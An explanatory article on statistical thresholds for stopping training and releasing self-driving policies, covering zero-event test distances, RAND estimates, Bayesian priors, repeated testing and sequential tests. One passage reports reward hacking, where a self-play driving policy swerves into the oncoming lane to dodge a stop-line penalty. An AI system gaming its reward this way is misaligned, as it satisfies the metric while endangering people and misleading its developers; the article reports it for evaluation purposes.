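# When is a simulated driving record good enough? Stopping thresholds for training and testing self-driving systems, and what they show about safety

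## The train-and-evaluate cycle and the decision to stop

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives a vehicle in place of a person. Its central component is the driving policy, the software that turns what the vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that engineers train on recordings of human driving or by trial and error in a simulator, so they have to test it to find out what the car will do at a given intersection because they can't tell from the code.

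A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers intend it to drive. One system's domain might be the surface streets of a single city, at up to 45 mph and without snow. A claim that the system is safe applies only to that domain.

Testing on public roads puts the people nearby at risk, and serious crashes are rare enough that a small test fleet may drive for years without one. Simulation avoids both problems. Kolly (2024) notes in *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* that simulating an automated driving system (ADS) is cheap and repeatable, runs at computer speed, and covers situations too dangerous to stage. Kolly works for MITRE, a non-profit research organization that has its own simulator to promote, but he openly explains why people hesitate to accept simulated results as safety evidence. The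 physics may lack validation, the scenarios may be too simple, and developers keep their tools secret, so outsiders cannot check the physics or the scenarios.

### One turn of the cycle

In a train-and-evaluate cycle, the team trains a policy, freezes one version as a candidate, runs it in simulation, reads the metrics, and then either changes the policy or stops. The team freezes the candidate because the results apply only to the version tested. Retraining changes the whole network, so a fix for one intersection can make the driving worse at another.

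Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe one such cycle in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They hope to run a real vehicle in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a map of that city with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode puts 32 vehicles into an area 200 meters square. Copies of the same policy drive all of them, which is called "self-play". A copy earns reward for reaching waypoints and loses it for hitting a vehicle, leaving the road or crossing the stop line at a red light. Early versions took sharp curves at physically impossible speeds, so the team limited tire friction and trained again.

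After eight to ten days of training on one processor, they fixed the settings and tested the policy on routes in CARLA, a different simulator. They ran each route three times because the outcome varies with the random seed. On one standard set of routes, their better policy completed 84% of the distance on average and had a driving score of 29 out of 100. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system they were following, had scored 93.

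To interpret the metrics, the team then watched 110 red-light violations. About 84% occurred because the two simulators had different rules. CARLA penalizes a car that has crossed the stop line but is not yet fully inside the intersection when the light changes, and the training simulator did not. In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, which spanned only its own lane. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the policy collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted. The violation total therefore included both a harmless difference between simulators and a dangerous maneuver. In the next cycle, the team might extend the line that triggers the penalty across the road, retrain the policy, and run the routes again.

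Companies run the cycle at a larger scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops at the American robotaxi firm. In the inner loop, the policy trains in simulation through rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, software flags poor driving by the fleet on real roads. Waymo then uses better alternatives as training data and checks the fix in the simulator. Waymo says a new version reaches the road only after a separate safety review.

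### Replay and closed-loop simulation

The test that takes the fewest resources is open-loop evaluation, in which the team feeds the candidate policy sensor data from a recorded drive and compares the path it proposes with the path the driver took. The recording stays the same whatever the policy proposes. In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change what happens next. If it brakes late, it ends up too close to the car ahead and has to deal with that.

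A survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), concludes that replay cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery from a mistake, which are a large part of how crashes happen. Replay scores still carry some information. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between scores on NAVSIM, which judges four-second stretches in open loop, and scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test whose routes last minutes. The study suggests that a snowball effect explains the remaining disagreement. A hesitation that does no harm within four seconds can make the car miss a green light, which leads to further problems later in the route. Replay can therefore serve as a first filter that takes little compute, but a collision figure meant as safety evidence should come from a closed-loop test.

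Some simulators are only partly closed-loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the policy's own car moves freely and gets a freshly simulated view, while everyone else follows recorded paths and does not react. The traffic stays realistic as long as the policy drives roughly as the recorded driver did. If it brakes earlier, the replayed car behind may hit it, and the record then includes a collision that an attentive human in that car would have avoided. Full closed-loop simulation removes this artifact but requires a model of how other people react, which may be wrong.

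### Simulated miles and selected scenarios

A team can also choose between simulating many miles of ordinary driving, where situations arise as they would on the road, and simulating specific situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars or a truck cutting in. Bench2Drive takes the second approach, with 220 routes that each contain one edge case. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), it is now the default closed-loop test for policies that learn the whole task from sensor data to driving.

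Selected scenarios find faults faster when the team guesses well about where the faults are. The trouble comes when someone reads the failure rate on such a suite as a crash rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, set out what the conversion needs. The operational design domain lists the situations that can occur. The operational profile adds how often each one does. If the policy fails in a share θᵢ of situations of type i, and that type makes up a share pᵢ of real driving, the overall probability of failure per situation is

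θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

In an invented example, a policy fails in 2% of the cases where a pedestrian steps out and in 0.01% of all other cases. A test suite split evenly between the two shows a failure rate of about 1%, far higher than the rate on roads where pedestrians rarely step out. If they do so in one situation out of 10,000, the real rate is about 0.01%. In a busy shopping district, where they do so in one out of 100, the rate is about 0.03%, three times as high for the same policy in the same design domain.

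As Zhao and colleagues point out, a team that has tested every type of scenario in the catalog still doesn't know the probability of a crash per mile. They regard the stopping rule for scenario-based testing as an open problem.

### Collision counts, speed and time between events

A collision count means little unless we know how much driving produced it and what counted as a collision. The Tartu policy had 15 collisions with other vehicles. In three a simulated car hit it from behind, in one a simulated car in the wrong lane hit it head-on, and in one the vehicle was already in collision when the route began. A count of "at-fault" collisions would drop some of these, and a count of injury crashes might drop most of them.

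The human figures used for comparison vary just as much. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for the United States and one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco. These rates differ by a factor of 32 because they cover different places and use different definitions of a crash.

Teams measure speed, or progress more broadly, because a car can avoid collisions by staying parked. They use either average speed in miles per hour, including stops, or the percentage of a route that the car completes. Progress and safety trade off against each other, and a combined score can hide the trade-off. In *WorkIng* (2026), a study of highway work zones, two policies finished within 0.02 of each other on a combined score from 0 to 1, although one drove more aggressively and the other committed proportionally fewer infractions. Replay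 would not have shown this difference, because the recording fixes the car's progress.

Time between events is the average number of driving hours from one event to the next, where the event might be a collision, an injury crash or a hard brake. It follows from the other two metrics. If r is the number of crashes per mile and v the average speed in miles per hour, then the hourly crash rate is r × v and the time between crashes is

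T = 1 / (r × v)

| Average speed | Crashes per million miles | Hours between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 1 | 50,000 |
| 10 mph | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10 mph | 2 | 50,000 |

The policies in the first two rows are equally likely to crash on a given trip, but the slower one looks twice as safe when measured in hours between crashes. The policy in the last row crashes twice as often per mile as the one in the first row, yet it would pass a threshold of 50,000 hours between crashes because it drives at half the speed. A team that tunes its policy toward a threshold in hours may therefore get slow driving and mistake it for safe driving. Slower driving can be safer, because impacts are gentler, but hours between crashes don't show whether it was. For a service that carries people over a distance, crashes per mile and average speed, reported together, are less likely to mislead.

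### Stopping and releasing

Teams tend to merge the decision to stop training with the decision to release a system. A team sets a stopping threshold to decide when to end the train-and-evaluate cycles, often because more training no longer improves the system much. It sets a release threshold to decide whether a candidate may drive on public roads in a specified way. The release decision depends on residual risk, the risk of harm that remains after all safety measures are in place.

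A plateau in training is not evidence of low risk. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained policies on growing numbers of maps. When policies trained without human driving data were tested among vehicles that follow a simple car-following rule, their at-fault collision rate fell from 42.8% with 10 maps to 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000. With 50,000 maps it was 3.8%, which is no better given the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. From this curve alone, a team would have good reason to stop adding maps but not to put the policy on a street. Conversely, a policy is sometimes fit for release while it is still improving, and the company goes on training its successor.

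Waymo distinguishes the metrics that guide development from the criteria for release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes "hillclimbing" metrics, which engineers measure often to see whether a change improved the software. These metrics inform the release review, but the formal decision is based on twelve other criteria, with targets that the company sets or reconfirms before each evaluation.

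### What counts as safe

The industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO (2022), the international standards body, applies this in its standard 21448 to a car in which nothing has broken but whose sensing or decisions are not good enough for the situation. Risk there combines the probability of harm with its severity. It becomes unreasonable when it is "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". No amount of simulation can supply that judgment. (Readers who look up the standard will find "driving policy" in it with another meaning, the rules for acceptable actions.)

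To make the judgment testable, ISO distinguishes acceptance criteria from validation targets. An acceptance criterion is the level of risk considered tolerable, such as an accident rate per kilometer derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a test result that would support the claim that the system meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behavior. One criterion may need several targets.

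If the acceptance criterion is at most one injury crash per million miles within the design domain, the validation target might be about three million simulated miles without an injury crash, assuming the team wants 95% confidence and the simulation is representative. The team then has to argue that meeting this target in simulation is evidence that the system will meet the criterion on the road. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), a specification, has clauses on choosing risk acceptance criteria and an example of validation by computing collision rates.

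The criterion is more complicated when events differ in severity. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) proposes a separate limit for each level of harm on how often events at least that serious may happen per unit of time in use. Under this scheme, a single collision caused by the car is enough for a fail, but a clean run doesn't establish how often serious events happen, which takes many runs to determine.

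Gigaflow shows how much a simulated test can differ from the road. According to Sisask and colleagues, its reported average was more than 3 million simulated km between incidents, counting collisions and departures from the road. That is nearly four times the human figure of 800,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two aren't directly comparable, because copies of the policy drove the other cars in the simulation and police reports leave out many minor scrapes that a simulator counts. Even moving a policy between simulators is hard. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team randomly varied how strongly the simulated cars responded to steering and acceleration during training.

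A number reached in simulation supports a claim about the road only if several conditions hold. The simulated event must correspond to the harm people care about, and the mix of situations must correspond to the operational profile. The simulator must model sensors, physics and other people's reactions accurately enough. There must be enough driving to rule out luck, including the luck that comes from trying many candidates against one threshold. The version that goes on the road must be the version the team tested.

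## How much event-free driving a safety claim needs

Suppose a team has frozen one candidate policy and will test it once, against an illustrative limit of one injury crash per million miles. A million simulated miles without an injury crash would be only weak evidence that the policy's rate is below the limit, because a policy exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of the same result.

### The zero-event rule

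To work out how many miles would be enough, statisticians usually treat the events as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If a policy has r events per mile and drives n miles, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−rn) × (rn)^k / k!

For zero events this reduces to e^(−rn), which shrinks as the distance grows. The team wants a distance at which a policy at the limit rate, r₀, would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−r₀n) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

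n = −ln(0.05) / r₀ ≈ 3.0 / r₀

With a limit of one injury crash per million miles, this gives the three million miles of the earlier example. A policy with twice that crash rate would drive three million miles without an injury crash only 0.25% of the time. If the candidate drives that far without one, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its injury crash rate is at most one per million miles.

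In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that "95% confidence" means a candidate whose event rate is above the limit would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a candidate with a clean record has a 95% chance of being good enough. That chance also depends on the mix of candidates tested. Suppose many developers each submit one candidate, and nine out of ten candidates have 1.5 times the limit rate while the tenth has half of it. The bad ones pass about 1% of the time and the good ones 22%, but because there are nine times as many bad ones, they make up 31% of the passes.

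### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes a constant event rate, independent events and one unchanged system. Driving doesn't quite meet any of these assumptions, and some departures from them distort the result more than others.

Crashes are more likely in rain and darkness, so the crash rate varies. This matters little if the test miles include rain and darkness as often as the operational profile does, because the rule then bounds the average rate, which is what the team wants to know. If the test leaves out rain, three million crash-free miles bound only the rate in dry weather.

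Dependence between events is more dangerous. Suppose injury crashes come in bunches of five, because every car in the fleet mishandles a new road layout until someone notices. A policy at the limit rate of one crash per million miles then averages one bunch per five million miles, and its chance of a clean record over three million miles rises from 5% to 55%. A team can create the same problem in simulation by running the same few routes repeatedly. A thousand runs of one route with small variations provide far less evidence than a thousand independent drives, and if the variations don't affect the policy at all, they provide no more evidence than a single run.

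The hardest requirement to meet is that the system stay unchanged. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this a condition of any reliability claim based on testing, yet teams change their policies all the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues partly defend treating the crash rate as constant while a learned policy evolves. They argue that if a separate, simpler safety system catches most of the policy's mistakes, the crash rate of the whole car may stay about the same. They call this a first approximation, and it doesn't apply to a candidate without such a backup.

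Software engineers have also tried to extrapolate the trend from one version to the next with reliability growth models. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight of these models to 528 disengagements (when control passed back to the human driver) from 51 months of Waymo's road tests. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for judging a system safe, because the latest software change may have made the system much worse and the model has no data on that until the next failure.

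### False passes and false rejections

The zero-event rule keeps false passes at 5% or below, but it also rejects most policies that are good enough. A policy with half the limit rate averages 1.5 injury crashes in 3.0 million miles. It has none only 22% of the time, so the team rejects it 78% of the time even though it is twice as safe as it needs to be. A policy needs a rate of about one-thirteenth of the limit to pass four times out of five.

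The team can reduce these false rejections by allowing some events and driving farther. The required distance is the one at which the Poisson probabilities from zero events to the allowed number add up to 5% for a policy whose event rate is exactly at the limit.

| Injury crashes allowed | Miles to drive | Pass probability at the limit rate | At half the limit rate | At a tenth of the limit rate |
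|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 5% | 77% | over 99.9% |

All four tests are equally likely to pass a policy at the limit, but the longer tests are less likely to reject a safer one. With three crashes allowed, a policy at half the limit rate still fails slightly more often than it passes, even after more than two and a half times the driving. Without driving farther, the team could get fewer false rejections only by accepting more false passes. If it allowed one crash in 3.0 million miles, a policy at half the limit rate would pass 56% of the time, but a policy at the limit would pass 20% of the time.

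The team has to choose the row before the test starts. If it plans for zero crashes, sees one, and then decides to drive on to 4.74 million miles under the one-crash rule, the chance of a false pass at the limit rate is 7.6% instead of 5%. (Testing one candidate after another raises it much further.)

### The RAND figures

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organization RAND, gives the best-known estimates of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. It used as benchmarks the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

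| Purpose of the test, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no events, that the rate is at or below the benchmark | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% below the benchmark, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

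The 275 million miles come from the zero-event rule. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial that either contains a death or doesn't, which at such low rates gives the same answer as the Poisson formula. They calculate that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. They call the distance a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. That assumption is very optimistic, since a fleet whose true fatality rate was 20% below the human rate would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

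To estimate a rate to within 20%, one has to observe a certain number of events, however long that takes. For 95% confidence the number is (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 deaths, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. For the comparison with human drivers, Kalra and Paddock use

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r))²

where r₀ is the human rate and r the lower rate that the cars are assumed to have. The 1.645 holds false passes to 5% and the 0.842 holds false rejections to 20%. Without the second term, the distance falls from 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but a fleet that really is 20% safer then fails half the time. At the assumed rate, about 99 people would die in the course of the 11 billion miles. The difference r₀ − r is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are very expensive to demonstrate. For a 5% improvement the distance is 215 billion miles.

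Kalra and Paddock point out that a false rejection also leads to deaths if it delays a technology that would have prevented crashes. They also list reasons why their own figures are too low. The human rate is an estimate from one year's data, and it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Drivers fail to report many injuries and crashes. If the human rate is uncertain too, a fair comparison takes more miles.

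The conclusion that developers can't show safety by test driving alone applies far more to deaths than to injuries. A fleet of 100 cars could drive the 3.9 million miles needed for injuries in two months, and a team with more time could choose a harder test. But the tests that need fewer miles cover the more common events, and a good injury record is evidence about deaths only if injuries in the policy's crashes are fatal about as often as those in human drivers' crashes.

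### From traffic statistics to a test distance

Annex C of ISO 21448 starts a step earlier than the RAND report by showing how a team might derive the limit rate itself. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reconstruct the derivation for automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when its software predicts a collision. The hazard they consider is that the car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind.

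The benchmark is the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, calculated by dividing the kilometers that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. Where the statistics are uncertain, the team uses the high estimate for kilometers and the low estimate for collisions, which makes human drivers look better and the requirement stricter. A factor below 1 then adjusts for collisions in which the human driver in front had good reason to brake, and a safety factor above 1 makes the limit stricter than the benchmark. The distance to drive without any unjustified braking is −ln(α) divided by the limit rate, where α is the accepted chance of a false pass.

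In an example with invented statistics, human drivers cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 2 million km. If a fifth of those collisions followed justified braking and are excluded, the rate is one per 2.5 million km. A safety factor of 2 sets the limit at one event per 5 million km. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes 15 million km of event-free driving.

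That number depends mostly on the developer's choices. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard requires a safety factor of at least 1 but prescribes no confidence level, though its own example uses 67%. In the invented case, a team that chose 67% and a factor of 1 would drive 2.8 million km, while one that chose 99% and a factor of 2 would drive 23 million km, more than eight times as far. Both could say they had followed the annex. Raising the confidence level from 67% to 99% alone multiplies the distance by 4.2. (Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6, which their formula yields for a starting point of 63%.) Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a system "met its validation target" unless the developer also states the benchmark, the safety factor and the confidence level.

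The annex also offers a way to shorten the test. The limit applies to collisions, but the test counts all unjustified braking, most of which hurts nobody. Suppose a car is close behind in 40% of cases, and its driver fails to stop in time in 25% of those. One braking in ten then leads to a collision, so the team can tolerate ten times as many brakings, and the required test distance falls from 15 million km to 1.5 million. The safety claim now depends on the two percentages as much as on the test. If one braking in five actually leads to a collision, a test with no unjustified braking only supports a collision limit twice as high as the one the team wanted. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation gives no confidence level for the percentages, and that an automated system may itself influence how often it gets into such situations.

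They found that the same derivation, applied to a system that does all the driving, gives distances too long for anyone to drive. They reviewed the proposed ways of reducing the distance, including simulation, and concluded that none can fully replace road testing.

### Giving credit for prior knowledge

The zero-event rule leaves out everything the team knew before the test, so a candidate with an independently verified emergency stop has to drive as far as one without it. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge. Before the test, the team writes down how probable it considers each possible event rate, which is called the prior distribution, and then updates it with the test record.

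When the record contains no events, the result depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, again requires 3.0 million miles for the illustrative limit. The Jeffreys prior, also standard, puts more weight on rates near zero and requires only 1.9 million. Statisticians consider both priors more or less neutral, but using the Jeffreys prior reduces the required driving by more than a third.

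Conservative Bayesian inference, which Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and others have adapted to self-driving cars, does not require a complete prior. The team making the safety claim states only what it can defend, for instance that it is 90% confident that the policy has reached its engineering goal, a rate well below the limit. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion after the test.

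For a record without events, the least favorable prior is easy to picture. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal and none of it below. It puts the remaining 10% just above the limit, since a policy that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal ε, p the limit and c the confidence wanted after the test, the distance comes to

n = ln( c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ) / (p − ε)

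Zhao and colleagues (2019) apply the method to RAND's fatality benchmark, with a goal 100 times stricter than the human rate. With 90% prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough, while 10% prior confidence requires 476 million. The zero-event rule requires 275 million. The other values in the table follow from the formula, including those in the last column, which are for the illustrative injury-crash limit, again with a goal 100 times stricter.

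| Prior confidence that the policy meets the goal | Death-free miles for the 2013 fatality rate | Miles without an injury crash, for a limit of one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 0.75 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

As the last row shows, someone who is already 95% sure before the test needs no test, so the method is risky if that confidence is unjustified. The mathematics is conservative about everything except this starting confidence of 90% or 95%, which needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest using historical evidence, such as how often earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This may work for a simple subsystem that brings the car to a stop, but a learned policy has little comparable history, and nobody can yet prove its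 design correct.

Betschinske and colleagues are skeptical because there is no accepted procedure for turning expert knowledge or data from an earlier product into a prior. Small changes in software can also cause large changes in behavior, so a predecessor's good record may not apply to the new product. Until such a procedure exists, they recommend the flat prior, which returns the requirement to 3.0 million miles. That seems right for a release threshold that outsiders have to trust. The conservative method is still useful within a company, because people using it must state how much of their confidence comes from the test and how much they had beforehand.

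Prior confidence also helps much less after a death. To support a fatality limit of 4.12 per billion miles after one death, a flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 3.88 billion. The least favorable prior here puts the 90% at the lowest rate the team considers possible instead of at the goal. The 2019 paper sets this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, on the grounds that a tire or an engine can always fail. A death is so unlikely at that rate that it strongly favors the pessimistic alternative, a policy with a fatality rate just above the limit, and many more miles without a death are needed to outweigh it. With the 90% at the goal, about 1.1 billion miles would be enough. No amount of driving, with or without deaths, lets the team claim a rate below the goal, because its prior confidence doesn't extend to any lower rate.

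Crude failure records can make a safety assessment dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be conservative. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this for a monitor that either lets the driving policy proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. Some logs record only that it failed, so the assessor has to reason about which kind of failure each one was. A team that plans to assess safety from its event log should therefore record the type of every failure from the start.

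### Claims that no test can support

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that some reliability requirements, which they called "ultra-high," are too strict for testing alone to confirm. Zhao and colleagues summarize the argument in their 2020 paper: gaining enough confidence would take an infeasible amount of failure-free operation. They also mention one death per 10 billion miles as a rate that self-driving cars might aim for. Under the zero-event rule, demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death, or nearly 1,400 years of driving for RAND's fleet of 100 cars.

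Without other evidence, an event-free test record supports confident predictions only about distances much shorter than the record itself. Starting from a flat prior, the probability of driving another m miles without an event after n event-free miles is n / (n + m). After 3 million event-free miles, the chance that the next 3 million will also be event-free is one half. Raising that chance to 99% would require a record of 297 million miles. A company that releases a policy to a large fleet wants to predict far more driving than it has tested.

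Other evidence has to make up the difference. In principle, conservative Bayesian inference can combine it with the test record, but a claim of ultra-high reliability would require very strong prior confidence. According to the 2019 paper, how to justify that confidence for self-driving cars is an unsolved problem. A team can set a threshold for injury crashes and test it. If it also states a threshold for deaths, it should say which part of the claim rests on driving and which on an argument about design or about how often injury crashes are fatal.

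### What simulation changes

Simulation can accumulate miles much faster than a test fleet. At 25 mph, 3.0 million miles take 120,000 hours of driving. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would need 50 days, while a thousand simulations running in parallel at ordinary speed would need five. The 275 million miles needed for a claim about deaths would take the fleet 12.5 years, but a thousand simulations at ten times ordinary speed would take about a month and a half. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, according to the 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues, and its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads. The simulated total is close to the 11 billion miles in the RAND report, although it was spread over many versions of Waymo's software.

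Because simulated miles are cheap, a team can also reduce false rejections without allowing more false passes. Simulated crashes injure nobody, so there is no reason to insist on a clean record. With the limit at one injury crash per million miles, a team can simulate 100 million miles and allow 83 crashes. A policy at the limit passes less than 5% of the time. A policy that is 20% better passes about two times in three, compared with one time in eleven under the rule that requires 3.0 million miles with no injury crashes. For a team that works mainly in simulation, the longer test with crashes allowed is therefore the better choice.

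The formulas also work with simulated miles, but they then bound the event rate in the simulator. If simulated pedestrians never step out from behind a bus, the test won't reveal that a policy can't handle this, however many miles it runs. More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but not the simulator's error. A 95% confidence level accounts only for chance, so a very long simulated test can produce a narrow range around a rate that is wrong for real roads.

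Simulated driving can also serve as prior knowledge, as Zhao and colleagues propose. A long clean record in simulation would raise the team's confidence that the policy has reached its goal, and conservative Bayesian inference would then reduce the distance left to drive on the road. On the fatality benchmark, raising prior confidence from 10% to 90% reduces that distance by about 400 million miles. Whether a simulated record justifies such an increase depends on how well the simulator's predictions have matched the road so far, which can't be established by adding simulated miles.

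## What repeated evaluation does to a threshold

The zero-event rule assumes that a team tests one frozen candidate once, over a distance it chose in advance. In a train-and-evaluate cycle, the team tests many candidates, keeps the best one, looks at results while a test is running, and trains on the failures. Each of these practices can make a threshold easier to pass by chance, and correcting for one does little to correct for the others. The examples in this section use the same illustrative limit of one injury crash per million miles.

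### Many candidates against one threshold

Suppose a team tests 20 candidates, each on 3.0 million fresh simulated miles, and looks for one without an injury crash. If all 20 have crash rates exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

When a candidate passes after others have failed, its record looks just like the record of a policy that passed on the first attempt, so nobody can interpret it without knowing how many failed. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which prevents it from changing a threshold afterward but doesn't correct for the number of attempts.

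The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each candidate can have at most a 0.25% chance of a false pass, and the zero-event distance becomes −ln(0.0025) = 6.0 million miles. This is only double the distance for a single test, because the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. The correction also works when the results are related. If the candidates are nearly identical and drive the same simulated miles, they tend to pass or fail together, and the uncorrected chance of at least one false pass is between 5% and 64%.

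The correction also makes good policies fail more often. A policy that crashes at half the limit rate now passes only 5% of the time instead of 22%. A longer test that allows some crashes again works better. Over 100 million simulated miles, the correction lowers the number of allowed crashes from 83 to 72. A policy with half the limit rate still passes more than 99% of the time, but one with a rate only 20% below the limit now passes one time in five instead of two times in three.

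Often the team doesn't know how many candidates it will test. It can then give each test a share of the 5% that shrinks fast enough for an endless series to add up to no more than 5%. One such rule gives test number j a false-pass chance of

αⱼ = 0.05 × 6 / (π²j²)

The rule works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. The zero-event distance for test j is about 3.5 + 2 ln(j) million miles.

| Test number | Allowed chance of a false pass | Miles without an injury crash |
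|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.5 million |
| 2 | 0.76% | 4.9 million |
| 5 | 0.12% | 6.7 million |
| 10 | 0.030% | 8.1 million |
| 20 | 0.0076% | 9.5 million |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 12.7 million |

These distances are practical to drive in simulation but much less so on the road. A team can keep them short by using ordinary metrics during development and saving the formal test for candidates it intends to release. Only tests that could have led to a release count toward j, provided that the formal test uses miles the team hasn't used in development.

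### Choosing the candidate with the best score

When a team ranks its candidates, the winner's score makes it look safer than it is, even if there is no threshold. If 20 equally safe candidates each drive far enough to have five collisions on average, a given candidate has two or fewer only 12% of the time, but the best of the 20 does 93% of the time. The best one has 1.4 collisions on average, so a team that reports this figure makes its policy look more than three times as safe as it is.

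Training software often makes this selection automatically. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, note that the official example for PyTorch, a neural network library, evaluates the network after every pass through the training data and keeps the version with the best score. They also cite an experiment with up to 10,000 random seeds on two image benchmarks, in which it was easy to find a seed with unusually good accuracy. A driving team that trains the same policy from 20 seeds and keeps the best is making the same kind of selection.

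Choosing the best-looking candidate is still sensible if the candidates differ in their true expected counts. Suppose those counts follow a gamma distribution, a common assumption for rates, with a mean of five and a standard deviation of one. A candidate with one observed collision then has an expected count of about 4.3. It is probably better than average, but most of its apparent lead over the average is luck.

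The remedy is to run the winner again on fresh miles and report only the second result. If all the candidates were equal, the winner will have about five collisions this time. A stricter threshold in the first round wouldn't remove the bias from the reported collision rate, and that bias would carry over into any prediction of fleet crashes based on the rate.

### Stopping or extending a test after looking at it

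Extending a failed zero-crash test once raises the chance of a false pass only to 7.6%. But if a team keeps extending the test, each time using the rule that allows one more crash, the chance reaches about 13% by the time it allows five crashes. If the team never stopped, it would eventually pass any policy whose crash rate is exactly at the limit, because random variation would at some point produce a record with few enough crashes to pass.

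In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the same problem with robot policies. They simulated comparisons between two equally good policies and applied a standard fixed-size test after every trial. The test's false positive rate rose above the 5% it was designed for.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, allows the team to look after every mile. The team names two rates, the limit r₀ and a lower rate r₁ that it would be happy with. After n miles and k injury crashes, it calculates how much more probable the record is at the good rate than at the limit:

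Λ = (r₁ / r₀)^k × e^((r₀ − r₁)n)

Every crash-free mile raises Λ slightly, and every crash lowers it. If the good rate is half the limit, each crash halves Λ. The team passes the candidate when Λ reaches 20, fails it when Λ falls to 0.2, and otherwise continues testing.

| Injury crashes so far | Pass on reaching | Fail if the latest crash came before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 million miles | – |
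| 1 | 7.4 million | – |
| 3 | 10.2 million | 0.9 million miles |
| 5 | 12.9 million | 3.7 million |
| 10 | 19.9 million | 10.6 million |

With these boundaries, a policy at the limit passes about 4% of the time and one at half the limit passes about 85% of the time. The test takes about 15 million miles on average for the better policy and 8.5 million for the one at the limit. A fixed-length test that is about as likely to pass the better policy needs 21.9 million miles and allows 14 crashes. Snyder and colleagues report that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that when there are only two possible crash rates, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

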